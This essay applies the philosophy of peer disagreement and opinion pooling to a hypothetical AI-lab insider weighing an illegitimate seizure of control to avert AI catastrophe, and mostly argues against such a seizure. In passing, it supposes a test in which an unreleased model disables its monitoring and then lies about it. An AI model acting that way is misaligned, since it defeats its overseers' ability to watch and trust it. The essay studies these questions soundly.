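Ten dissenting colleagues seem to give A more reason to worry than one does, provided they reached their views separately. Elga thinks that if 99 peers have each independently worked out the same answer, a lone dissenter should become very confident that the 99 are right. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Thomas Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." He borrows an example from G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. Counting the philosophers on each side would mostly show how many students each university had taught.

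A small example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose A wants to know whether regulators would act if somebody showed them the evidence, and starts out thinking yes and no equally likely. Each colleague gets questions of this kind right 60% of the time. If one colleague says yes, A should be 60% confident. If ten colleagues say yes, and each reached that answer independently, A's confidence should be

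$$\frac{0.6^{10}}{0.6^{10}+0.4^{10}}\approx 0.98.$$

But if nine of them would have repeated whatever the first one said, A should stay at 60%.

The minority's answer can be more likely to be right when the majority's judgments aren't independent. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and each independent judgment is right 60% of the time. If seven colleagues say yes and three say no, all independently, the chance that the answer is yes is about 84%. But if the seven all took their answer from the same mentor while the three worked alone, the seven count as one judgment, and the chance that the answer is no is about 69%.

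Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett sets out, holds that borrowed opinions can have value. Somebody who adopts a mentor's view after checking the reasoning, or at least checking that the mentor is reliable, has added some judgement of their own. Lackey wouldn't count a person as a peer if they would repeat anything the mentor said, because they would be reasoning too badly. She concludes that we don't need a special rule against counting dependent opinions.

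Barnett accepts much of this but keeps the rule. In his view, an extra opinion adds nothing if A could have been certain, before hearing it, that it would match one A already had. If a student copies a classmate's answer but would catch half of her mistakes, his agreement is some extra evidence, because he might have disagreed. If he double-checks but never changes an answer, his agreement adds no evidence.

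Opinions can also be dependent without anybody copying. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex by its strut and one person, Dawn, who goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, an onlooker should consider both answers equally likely, because everyone using the strut would give the same answer.

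AI researchers who all extrapolate from the same few graphs are in a similar position, whichever way the graphs point. Hiring can also make agreement less informative. People who fear extinction may choose to work together, and if a team recruits only people who share that fear, their agreement is very weak evidence about extinction because the recruitment policy largely explains it. The same applies to a team whose worried members have all resigned. Samuel Marks has the impression that senior people at Anthropic are the most concerned. That could be because people grow more worried as they learn more, or because worried people are more likely to stay and be promoted.

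### Who gains from being believed?

Goldman's list also includes interests, which give A an excuse to discount B. If B owns shares in the company, a slowdown in AI development would cost B money. B may also find it more comfortable to think that their work isn't about to kill everyone.

A has interests as well. A may own the same shares, and a warning that could lose A money is a little more credible. But expecting a catastrophe can also make A's work feel very important, and if all of A's friends expect one too, changing sides would be lonely. The biggest problem is that A's argument concludes that A, or people A trusts, should be in charge.

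Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning that AI could kill everyone, thinks people should distrust arguments for seizing power. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that humans evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are better than the corrupt people in power, and then to become corrupt themselves. People with this flaw, which he calls "corrupted hardware", will tend to see seizing power as noble and unselfish whether or not it is, so its seeming noble is not much evidence that it would do any good.

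Suppose, for illustration, that people who consider seizing power feel justified in 95% of the cases where it would do good and in 80% of the cases where it would not. Feeling justified then multiplies the odds that it would do good by only 95/80, or about 1.2. Odds of 1 to 20 would rise to about 1 to 17.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should follow a rule against cheating to seize power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe." He includes real benefits because someone told only to distrust apparent ones will answer that theirs is real. He also considers a thought experiment in which philosophers stipulate that killing one person is certain to save five. He imagines replying that a human being can't be that certain, though he admits that this looks like a dodge. A's position is weaker than the one in the thought experiment, since nobody has stipulated that seizing control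 would work.

This argument has gaps. The essay offers little evidence for its evolutionary story, and one reader responded that Yudkowsky should define corruption and check whether people in power are more corrupt than everyone else. The argument also bears mainly on premises 4 and 5, where A's judgement favours A. It is a weaker reason to doubt that catastrophe is likely, since many people believe it is without wanting to seize control. And a rule without exceptions would forbid a seizure of power even if it were the only way to save everyone. Yudkowsky knowingly accepts that consequence because he doesn't trust people to recognise the exception.

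In 2008 Yudkowsky exempted AI systems from the rule because he regarded the tendency to be corrupted by power as a biological adaptation, which he expected a well-designed AI to lack. Anthropic is more cautious about its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, keeps their ethical judgement within fixed limits, mainly because "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail." This is much the same remedy as Yudkowsky's, applied to a flaw in training instead of one in human nature. The document also counts an illegitimate seizure of power using AI by "a group of humans—including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself" among the most catastrophic outcomes. An Anthropic insider who seized control would be doing something their employer has publicly put in that category.

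### Evidence that only one side has seen

B's opinion is worth less to A if A has seen important evidence that B hasn't. Elga imagines that he normally trusts his local weather forecaster completely. Today she thinks there is a 5% chance of rain, but he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, and he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. If $P'$ stands for the forecaster's probabilities and $P$ for his own, then

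$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{she has } P')=P'(\text{rain}\mid\text{seeding}).$$

A doesn't trust B that completely, but can still use the idea. Suppose A has tested an unreleased model and watched it switch off its monitoring and then lie about it. B works on another team and doesn't know about the test, so B's 1% estimate doesn't take it into account. A needs the estimate B would give after hearing about the test, which might be 20% or 2%. If B has always expected models to do such things and still puts the risk at 1%, learning A's secret would change B's estimate very little.

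B may also know things A doesn't, such as that a new safeguard has just caught several models misbehaving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Richard Feldman replies similarly to people who appeal to private evidence. In his example, two people with equally good eyesight look at the same college lawn, and one seems to see the dean there while the other sees nobody. Each has an experience the other lacks. Feldman thinks both should become much less confident, because neither has any reason to think their own experience is the better guide.

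A can show B a test result, unlike an experience or a hunch that A can't put into words. Once B has seen the result, A no longer has an advantage. If B still says 1%, they are again disagreeing about shared evidence, and A can no longer explain B's view by B not having seen the result.

A confidentiality agreement is hardly a reason for A to withhold the result if A is prepared to seize control unlawfully. Showing the evidence to colleagues, directors or a regulator is also one of the milder options that A must rule out for premise 3 to be true.

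## What should the insider believe if conciliationism is right?

Suppose A and B have shared all their evidence and regard each other as peers, but A still puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% and B at 1%. According to *conciliationism*, people who learn that a peer disagrees with them should move their credence substantially towards the peer's. So A should become less worried about catastrophe, and B should usually become more worried. How far they should move is less clear, because A could end up anywhere from about 25% down to 1%, depending on the method.

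### Why give a peer equal weight?

Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) adds details to the example of the friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have done this for years, and when their answers have differed, each has been right about half the time. Neither is especially tired, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should now regard $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

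This is so even if both friends are very good at arithmetic. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, gives figures for two copy-editors who count the mistakes in the same articles. They agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree 10% of the time, with each being right in half of the disagreements. Before comparing answers, each can be 85% confident. Once they find that they disagree, they know they are in the last group, so for each of them

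$$P(\text{I am right}\mid\text{we disagree})=\frac{0.05}{0.10}=0.5.$$

Elga calls this the *equal weight view*. On his account, A should ask what chance A would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. The circumstances matter, so if A knows that B can't think straight in hot weather and the office is sweltering, A may favour A's own answer. If B is a peer and no such circumstance applies, that chance is 50%.

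Elga argues that rejecting the view leads to an absurd result. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of them without learning the results. If one friend is entitled to be 70% confident of having picked the right horse whenever they disagree, then after 100 disagreements that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude from the disagreements alone that the other was a worse judge. A would be doing much the same by treating a string of unresolved arguments with B about AI as evidence of being the better forecaster.

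The equal weight view depends on Independence, Christensen's rule against using the disputed reasoning to discount a peer's opinion. For example, the friend who calculated $43 can't argue, "The answer is $43, so you must have made a mistake."

But if the other friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks it would be reasonable to dismiss the answer. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, whoever does it, and the friend who said $450 evidently didn't check. Neither A, at 50%, nor B, at 1%, has a comparable check on the other's estimate, and informed people have published estimates at least as extreme in both directions.

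Christensen also describes two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same data. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. This is closer to A and B's situation, because the forecasters are making judgements that no calculation can settle. Christensen thinks they should move their estimates towards each other, and that people with excellent reason to regard each other as peers should come close to splitting the difference. But A and B don't have the forecasters' long record of predictions, so it is less certain that they are peers.

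Richard Feldman, another early defender of the view, puts it in terms of outright belief. He says that if one peer believes something and the other denies it, both should suspend judgement. This is little help to A, who at 50% has arguably suspended judgement already and needs a way to combine two credences.

### Pooling 50% and 1%

A *pooling rule* is a formula that combines several people's credences into one. The simplest is the average:

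$$\frac{0.50+0.01}{2}=0.255.$$

One natural argument for 25.5% is that if A thinks the evidence is equally likely to support 50% or 1%, A should average the two.

One weakness of averaging is that differences between very small probabilities barely affect the result. If B had said one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, B would have thought catastrophe a hundred times less likely, but the average would only have fallen to 25.0%.

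Another rule works with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A's odds are 0.5/0.5, or 1. B's are 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. The *geometric mean* of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the pooled odds are

$$\sqrt{1\times\frac{1}{99}}\approx 0.1005,$$

and the pooled probability is

$$\frac{0.1005}{1+0.1005}\approx 0.091.$$

With this rule, A and B should both say about 9.1%. If B had said one in 10,000, the result would have been about 1%. The geometric mean reflects B's confidence, but it also allows one overconfident sceptic to sharply lower the group's estimate. If B had said zero, the pooled figure would be zero whatever A thought.

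An advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same answer whether A and B pool before or after they get new evidence. Suppose they both think a test result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, so each multiplies their odds by ten. With the geometric mean, they reach about 50% in either order. With the average, they reach 77% if they pool first and 50% if they pool afterwards, although the information is the same.

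A defender of averaging has the good reply that the result was more likely on A's estimate than on B's, so it is also some evidence that A is the better judge. After learning the result, A and B should no longer weight their estimates equally, and if they adjust the weights properly they get 77% either way.

Another rule multiplies the odds without taking the square root. That gives odds of 1/99, or a probability of 1%, so A moves all the way to B's estimate and B doesn't move, because under this rule an estimate of 50% counts as having no opinion. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend the rule for cases in which someone hears opinions about different questions one after another and adjusts related beliefs each time. They prove that, among rules that meet four modest conditions, such as treating both people alike, only this one guarantees the same final beliefs whichever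 opinion comes first. They don't claim that it is always the best rule.

Multiplying the odds makes most sense when people have separate evidence. Christensen imagines a doctor who is 97% confident in a drug dose and asks a colleague, who independently arrives at 96%. The doctor should become more confident, but averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%. Multiplying the odds raises it to about 99.9%. This is one reason Christensen denies that giving equal weight always means averaging.

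Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that which pooling rule to use depends partly on whether people's probabilities rest on shared or private information. A and B have shared their evidence, so multiplying would count it twice. Even if their evidence were separate, they would need to know their starting probabilities. If both had started at 1%, then B's evidence changed nothing, A's raised the probability to 50%, and their combined estimate should be 50%.

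The average and the geometric mean are therefore the more plausible rules for A and B. Neither is obviously better, and A can't choose one just because it gives the higher number. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2024) also surveys methods that use imprecise probabilities, which represent an opinion by a range or set of numbers. A could then say only that the danger lies somewhere between 1% and 50%, which can't support a claim that catastrophe is likely.

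Pooling also affects A's other beliefs. Suppose A's 50% consists of 40% for AI escaping human control and 10% for people misusing it, and B is A's peer only on the first, which B puts at 1%. If A averages that figure and changes nothing else, A has 20.5% for loss of control, 10% for misuse and 50% for no catastrophe, which add up to only 80.5%. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) show in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* that several obvious ways of making equal weight precise have problems. Justin reports that they suggest making the smallest further changes that restore a total of 100%.

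### Adding more colleagues

Now suppose A has several sceptical colleagues who each say 1%.

| Colleagues at 1% | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Odds multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 2.5% | About 1 in 96 million |
| 9 | 5.9% | 1.6% | Less than 1 in 900 quadrillion |

The last column shows how badly multiplying goes wrong when everyone has read the same papers. Nobody in the group thinks the chance is lower than one in 100, and they have no separate evidence that would justify a lower estimate.

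The other columns assume that each colleague reached 1% independently. If nine colleagues are repeating one person's opinion, they count as one, and A goes back to 25.5% or 9.1%. A real team would probably also include people between the two extremes. If A says 50% and four colleagues say 20%, 5%, 1% and 1%, the average is 15.4% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 6.3%.

### What A and B should each give up

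With a credence of 50%, A estimated a 32% chance that seizing control would avert a catastrophe that nothing milder could avert. If A replaces that credence with the pooled one and keeps the other assumptions, the chance falls to about 16% using the average or 6% using the geometric mean. A may have felt that anyone who saw the evidence clearly would see that the seizure was necessary, but A can no longer be confident of that.

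Even a 9.1% chance of catastrophe within five years is still higher than the five-year chance implied by spreading Hubinger's minimum estimate evenly over his decade. Whether a chance of that size could justify coercing anyone is a moral question that no pooling rule can answer.

B also has to revise, from 1% to 9.1% or 25.5%. A conciliationist can't treat expert disagreement about AI only as a reason not to worry, which is how people often cite it. If B opposed expensive precautions because the chance of catastrophe was only 1%, B now needs a different reason. Multiplying the odds would leave B at 1%, but that rule suits people who have separate evidence.

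B's change of mind would also weaken the case for seizing control. A had some reason to think lawful remedies would fail, because colleagues and officials who put the danger at 1% were unlikely to support drastic precautions. If they conciliated and raised their estimate to 9%, many of them might support much stronger precautions than before.

B may refuse to revise their view. On Christensen's account, that would be B's mistake, and A should still take B's original judgement into account. Even someone who assessed the evidence correctly would be ignoring evidence of a possible error if they ignored a peer.

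In practice, colleagues who have argued for years may have conciliated already. B might have arrived at 0.1% from the evidence alone, then raised it to 1% because people like A were so worried. A should then pool with the 0.1%, since A's opinion has already influenced the 1%. Likewise, if A was at 80% before meeting B, the 80% should be pooled instead of A's current 50%. But A and B may be unable to reconstruct what they would have thought alone.

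### Does the view demand too much?

A might object that reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently, so neither of them has made a mistake. Christensen answers with a case in which two doctors disagree about a seriously ill patient. The first doctor gives 65% to one diagnosis and 35% to another, and the second doctor reverses the figures. The treatment for the diagnosis the first doctor favors is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that the colleague's opinion is just as well supported and prescribe the painful treatment anyway. A would be exposing far more people to the consequences of A's way of weighing the evidence.

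Even if both estimates are reasonable, they can't be equally accurate. In *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, Christensen distinguishes peers who are equally likely to be rational from peers who are equally likely to be accurate. A thermometer isn't rational, but its reading can be a good reason to change one's mind about the temperature. If B's estimates tend to be as accurate as A's, A has a reason to move toward B's estimate without having to think either of them is irrational.

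Another common worry is that conciliationism leads to widespread scepticism. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree about nearly every important question in politics, religion and philosophy, so conciliationism might seem to imply that nobody should have firm opinions about any of them. Elga replies that people on opposite sides of such disputes often don't count as peers, for the reasons he gives in the case of Ann and Beth. Christensen accepts more of the sceptical conclusion. He points out that peers rarely disagree about large parts of mathematics, science and everyday life. Disagreement is common where evidence is limited or people are bad at responding to it, and he thinks people should be less confident in those areas.

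Christensen concedes that conciliating could have a downside, since research may go better when different people are irrationally devoted to different theories. A company might benefit from one researcher who is convinced its safety methods will fail and spends every day trying to prove it. That conviction would help the researcher find faults, but it wouldn't be a sound basis for taking over the company.

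The objection that conciliationism throws away good evidence is harder to answer. In Thomas Kelly's version, which Christensen adapts, two equally reliable people, Rita and Wayne, study evidence that supports a credence of 0.8. Rita says 0.8 and Wayne says 0.2, so they compromise on 0.5. The evidence itself seems to play no part in that result. If two people both misread the evidence and said 0.2 and 0.4, they would settle on 0.3, and it would be odd to call that rational.

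Christensen agrees that it wouldn't be fully rational. He regards conciliationism as an account of how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and responding well to that doesn't make up for misreading the rest. Wayne therefore has more reason to change his credence than Rita does. This seems right, but Rita still has to give up a correct credence. Insider A may be in Rita's position. If the evidence does support 50%, conciliating would make A's estimate much worse, and the mistake could be fatal. If A is in Wayne's position, conciliating might prevent a coup based on a misreading. A can't tell which position it is by rereading the evidence, because Wayne would also find his own reading convincing.

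### Should conciliationists give up conciliationism?

Philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about conciliationism itself. In *No hope for conciliationism*, Dixon (2024) sets out the problem in three steps. If peers recognise that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend belief in it. Peers recognise that they disagree about conciliationism. So they should suspend belief in conciliationism.

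If the argument works, conciliationism's defenders are irrational by their own standards, though this doesn't prove that conciliationism is false. Dixon compares them to someone who says that it is raining but that they don't believe it. He adds that any solution will rely on premises that some other peer rejects, so it will fail by the same reasoning. He concludes that the problem is almost certainly permanent and that philosophers should abandon conciliationism.

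Christensen had already pointed out that much weaker principles share the problem. Someone who reaches a conclusion after ten minutes of casual thought should surely become less confident on learning that many better-informed people have studied the question at length and have independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. But if enough experts rejected this principle, it would give its own supporters a reason to doubt it. So the fact that a principle can undermine itself doesn't show that it is false. Christensen admits that conciliationism is in a worse position, because philosophers actually disagree about it, and says that its defenders should not be confident that it is correct.

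Justin's defence separates four claims that the debate had run together:

- Peers are people in an equally good position to have accurate beliefs about the question.
- Reasons for discounting a peer must be independent of the disputed reasoning.
- Peers should give each other's beliefs equal weight.
- Evidence about how reliably one has judged a question should affect one's belief about the question itself.

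Many well-known objections, including that conciliationism is self-defeating and throws away evidence, apply to the last claim. That claim covers more than disagreement. It applies just as much to the medical resident who has been awake for 36 hours, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why the resident should remain as confident as ever in the diagnosis. Justin doesn't claim to prove it, but he argues that if higher-order evidence should affect people's beliefs at all, conciliationism probably follows.

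He also replies to Dixon, whose first step has peers suspending belief altogether. If they adjust their credences instead, a defender of conciliationism can remain fairly confident in it as long as most peers favour it. For example, if seven philosophers give it 90% and three give it 10%, the average is 66%. So conciliationism needn't always defeat itself. Whether it does now depends on how many philosophers accept it, and Christensen thought opinion was about evenly divided when he considered the question. If five philosophers held each credence, the average would be 50%.

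Justin's separation of the claims helps A more than his reply to Dixon does. The separation shows that A can't dismiss B's disagreement on general grounds and still take tiredness, bias and the attractions of power seriously as reasons for self-doubt. Justin acknowledges that it leaves open how much any of this evidence should change A's mind.

Doubts about conciliationism wouldn't fully restore A's original credence either. Suppose A thinks conciliationism, which would put A at 9.1%, is as likely to be right as a rival view that would let A stay at 50%. Averaging the two credences is crude, but it would put A at about 30%.

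## What may the insider believe if a steadfast view is right?

Under conciliationism, A's credence in catastrophe would fall well below 50%. On a *steadfast view*, people may sometimes keep their credence, or nearly keep it, after learning that a peer disagrees. A could then listen to B's case, find nothing new in it, and still think catastrophe is as likely as not. Philosophers have defended steadfast views on very different grounds. Some of their arguments support A only if A is right, and others support B just as much.

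### Being right about the evidence

The argument for splitting the difference relies on symmetry. A and B are equally informed and equally careful, so A seems to have no grounds for preferring A's own answer. Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, replies that A and B were equals before they looked at the evidence, but one may since have judged it well and the other badly, which is surely relevant to which of them to believe. A can think that B judged this evidence badly without thinking that B is a worse judge in general, just as one chess player can beat another of equal skill in a particular game.

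On this *right-reasons view*, what A may believe depends on what the evidence actually supports. If it supports 50%, A may stay at 50% and B should move up to it. Kelly suggests that if A also counted B's opinion, A might be counting the same evidence twice. Insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive recklessly. But if an insurer knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, that driver's age would add nothing. In the same way, B's verdict may add nothing once A has seen everything B has seen. Kelly doesn't regard this argument as decisive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply to it. When a forensic expert concludes that the evidence in a case points to the defendant's guilt, that conclusion seems to be evidence of guilt in addition to the evidence the expert examined.

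Kelly also argues that possible disagreement can matter as much as actual disagreement. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute, the survivors would all agree, but their position would be no better supported. By the same reasoning, A's forecast would be no better supported if the company fired everyone who doubted the forecast.

On the right-reasons view, A may stay at 50% only if A has judged the evidence correctly, as Rita did and Wayne didn't. If the evidence supports 1%, A should drop all the way to 1%, which is further than averaging or the geometric mean would have taken A. If it supports 10%, A and B are both wrong. A can't tell by rereading the evidence whether A is more like Rita or Wayne. Kelly accepts that people are extremely fallible about what their evidence supports, and he later observed that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning to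 the person doing it.

Kelly himself came to think that even someone who has judged correctly can't ignore a peer. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly sees that the proof is sound. One by one, without consulting each other, the mathematician's colleagues examine the proof and declare it unsound. Kelly thinks the mathematician can't reasonably stay almost certain of the proof once the whole field has rejected it. The mathematician has no "God's-eye point of view" from which to see who has made the mistake. Each verdict must count for something, because if the first didn't, the mathematician could go to the second colleague exactly as confident as before, and so on through the whole field.

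Kelly's later position is the *total evidence view*. It holds that A should weigh both the evidence about AI and the fact that A and B read it differently, and that neither automatically outweighs the other. A proof is such strong evidence that someone who has one can stay largely confident even if a colleague rejects it. When the original evidence is slight, the opinions of peers can far outweigh it, and they count for more as more people reach them independently.

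Kelly gives no formula, but a crude one shows how his view differs from conciliationism. Suppose A and B should give equal weight to the credence that the evidence supports and to the average of their own credences, which is 25.5%. If the evidence supports 50%, they should both settle on

$$\frac{0.50+0.255}{2}\approx 0.38,$$

and if it supports 1%, on

$$\frac{0.01+0.255}{2}\approx 0.13.$$

In both cases, A and B end up with the same credence because they now have the same total evidence, and A's credence falls. A still can't tell which credence is right without knowing what the evidence supports.

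The evidence about AI and extinction is mostly trends, experiments on today's systems, and arguments about systems that don't exist yet. It includes some worrying results, but nothing as conclusive as a proof. By Kelly's account, colleagues' opinions should therefore count for a good deal on this question, provided the colleagues aren't all repeating each other.

Kelly does offer A a respectable way to stop regarding B as a peer. Suppose a student seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar, but over the term keeps relying on flimsy arguments and answering objections weakly. Kelly thinks a classmate could reasonably conclude, from their disagreements alone, that the student isn't a peer after all. This goes against Independence, the rule that A can't use the disputed reasoning to discount B. The classmate is reasonable only if the arguments really were flimsy, and Kelly admits that they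 would seem just as flimsy to someone too dogmatic to see their merits. After years of arguing, A and B will probably each have a low opinion of the other's replies.

### Trusting one's own judgement

Peter van Inwagen disagreed with David Lewis about free will, although he greatly admired Lewis's ability as a philosopher and Lewis knew all of his arguments. Van Inwagen has suggested that people in this position may have some insight they can't communicate. *Reasonable Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues on his behalf that philosophers must have beliefs they can't share, because the beliefs they can share don't explain why their disagreements are so persistent. According to the post, van Inwagen doesn't argue that any particular philosophical position is justified.

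A might well have an insight of this sort. Experienced people in many trades know more than they can say, and people who have trained AI models for years may have a sense of how models go wrong that they couldn't put in a report. But B may have spent the same years acquiring a sense that the problems are manageable, which is just as hard to put into words. Feldman's example of the two people looking for the dean makes the same point. A needs some reason to think that A's insight is better than B's. A long record of correct hunches would be a good reason, but A could show that record to B.

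Other philosophers argue that people have to trust their own faculties in a way they can't trust anyone else's. A must rely on A's own judgement even to decide that B is reliable. David Enoch and Ralph Wedgwood both appeal to this kind of self-trust, and Wedgwood concludes that some bias towards oneself is rational. Richard Foley, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, thinks he may approach a disagreement "using the faculties, procedures, and opinions I have confidence in", even when those are what the other person is challenging.

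This seems true but incomplete, because A also relies on A's own faculties to judge that B is careful and well informed. Trusting them includes trusting that judgement. The encyclopedia compares the position to a well-known illusion in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. The line still looks longer after someone has measured both, but that is no longer a good reason to believe that it is. Self-trust would also seem to allow a novice to ignore an expert, which hardly anyone accepts. A is the novice on how legislatures behave in a crisis and what usually follows a coup.

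If self-trust justifies A in keeping their own figure indefinitely, it also justifies B in keeping theirs, and a third insider in staying convinced that slowing AI development would be the real catastrophe. Kelly has doubts about splitting the difference, but he agrees with Elga that people shouldn't give their own opinions extra weight just because they hold them.

### Is A sure enough to stand firm?

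Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, thinks that neither side in this debate is right about every case. On her *justificationist view*, the force of a disagreement depends on how confident people were justified in being beforehand and on what they know about their own condition. In one of her examples, her colleague Harry denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and she sees no reason to become less sure that it does. One of them must be malfunctioning badly, and she knows much more about her own state than about Harry's. She may know, for instance, that she isn't exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, but not whether he is, so it is more reasonable to suspect that something is wrong with him. When friends get different answers for a restaurant bill, nobody starts out nearly so sure, and Lackey agrees with the conciliationists that both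 should give way.

A belief doesn't have to be as certain as arithmetic to qualify. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, cites two of Lackey's more ordinary examples: the location of a favourite restaurant where someone has eaten for 15 years, and the belief that something has just flown past the window. A forecast of AI catastrophe has little in common with either. A has no comparable record of such forecasts coming true, and even safety leaders who answered the same question differed by as much as 90 percentage points. A credence of 50% is also not a firm belief that catastrophe is coming. A would need to be highly justified in believing that the evidence supports something near 50% and not 1%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure at present, whether of A's 50% or B's 1%.

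Some of A's narrower beliefs could qualify. If A watched a model switch off its own monitoring and B says this never happened, A may reasonably suspect that somebody has misinformed B. A could probably also dismiss a colleague who put the chance of catastrophe at exactly zero. But neither belief would justify dismissing B's 1%, so on the main question Lackey's view requires A to revise about as much as conciliationism does.

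Even strong beliefs may need revising more often than Lackey allows. In a case that Besong adapts, Keith sees Tom Grabit, a student he knows well, steal a library book. He calls out Tom's name and the thief runs. Keith's colleague Terence then tells him that Tom had said he would be thousands of miles away that day, and that he has an identical twin. Keith had excellent reason to be confident, and he knows more about his own mental state than about Terence's. On the simplest reading of Lackey's view, he could remain just as sure that he saw Tom, which Besong considers implausibly dogmatic. A colleague might likewise tell A that a regulator already has the alarming test results and is preparing to act. If A had never considered this, A would have to reconsider even a very confident belief that nobody would step in.

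### When both estimates are reasonable

The positions above mostly assume that when two peers share their evidence and disagree, one of them has misjudged it. According to *permissivism*, the same evidence can support more than one reasonable credence. Kelly, who accepts this, imagines somebody with a credence of 0.7 who thinks a slightly lower one would also have been perfectly reasonable. If this person meets somebody with that lower credence, neither has discovered a mistake, so it isn't obvious why either should change their credence.

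A and B are much further apart than that, but they could have got there from different starting points. Suppose both follow Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, and agree that everything they have seen is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each then multiplies their starting odds by four. If A started at 20% and B at about 0.25%, their odds are now

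$$4\times\frac{1}{4}=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\times\frac{1}{396}=\frac{1}{99},$$

which correspond to 50% and 1%. Neither has made any error in handling the evidence. They couldn't have ended up like this from the same starting point. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities, update them in this way, and have common knowledge of one another's opinions can't go on disagreeing.

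How far this helps A depends on which starting points are reasonable. On the most permissive Bayesian view, any consistent set of probabilities is reasonable. Christensen points out that someone could then rationally believe, on our current evidence, that Elvis is alive. Most permissivists would rule out starting points that lead to such beliefs. But if the reasonable range is narrow, a gap as wide as the one between 1% and 50% is itself a sign that somebody has made a mistake.

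If the range is wide enough for both, A can keep the 50% without being irrational, but still has to explain why A would be right and B wrong. A can't cite better evidence or reasoning, because by assumption A and B are equal in both. A has to believe that A's starting point happens to lead to the truth more reliably. Christensen imagines two detectives with equally good records, Bruno and Callie, who study the same file and suspect different people. An oracle tells them that both have reasoned perfectly. Bruno still has good reason to become less confident, because in past disagreements Callie has been right as often as he has. So permissivism rebuts the charge that A is irrational, but gives A no assurance of being right.

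Permissivism also weakens the necessity claim. If 1% is a reasonable response to the evidence, then someone can reasonably look at that evidence and not think that catastrophe is likely. On B's figures, seizing control had less than a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe that nothing milder could avert. A would have to tell B, in effect, "You haven't made a mistake, but I'm taking control because I had a different starting point." Without permissivism, A could at least say that B had misread the evidence, but A would need grounds for thinking that B, rather than A, had misread it.

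A defender of the necessity claim could reply that rescuers don't need everyone else to share their estimate. If one passer-by reasonably thinks a child in a locked car is in danger and another reasonably doubts it, the first may still break the window. That seems right, but whether it also holds for something as harmful as seizing power depends on how good the evidence must be to justify harming people, which permissivism doesn't settle.

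### The Challenger engineers

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the case that makes deferring to colleagues look most dangerous. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared the cold would make the rubber seals in the boosters too stiff to work, and they didn't want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA managers objected that seals had also been damaged on a warm flight. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The temperature was 36°F (2°C) when Challenger took off. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

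If the engineers had compromised with the managers that night, they would have become less confident of something true. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, found a similar disagreement about the shuttle in general. Working engineers put the chance of losing one at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The average of the two estimates is about 1 in 200, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 3,100, both of which are further from the actual rate than the engineers' estimate.

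Even so, a conciliationist can explain the case fairly well. The engineers who objected knew the seals better than the managers did, so the managers weren't their peers on that question. The managers also had a schedule to keep, which gave the engineers a reason, independent of the disputed data, to discount the managers' view.

The right-reasons view fits the case too, because the flight records supported the engineers. The commission noted that the managers had looked only at flights with seal damage. Across all flights, the seals were damaged on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Anyone could have checked that comparison, and it would probably have done more to persuade NASA than the engineers' conviction could. People remember Challenger because the dissenters were right, and few remember objections to launches that went well, so the case can't show how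 often overruled specialists are right.

The case clearly supports pressing a warning. Delaying a launch does little harm compared with losing seven lives, so even a 5% chance of disaster would have justified waiting for warmer weather. The engineers could have moved a long way towards the managers' estimate and still insisted on a delay. Similarly, A could come down from 50% to 9% and keep arguing just as hard for slower development.

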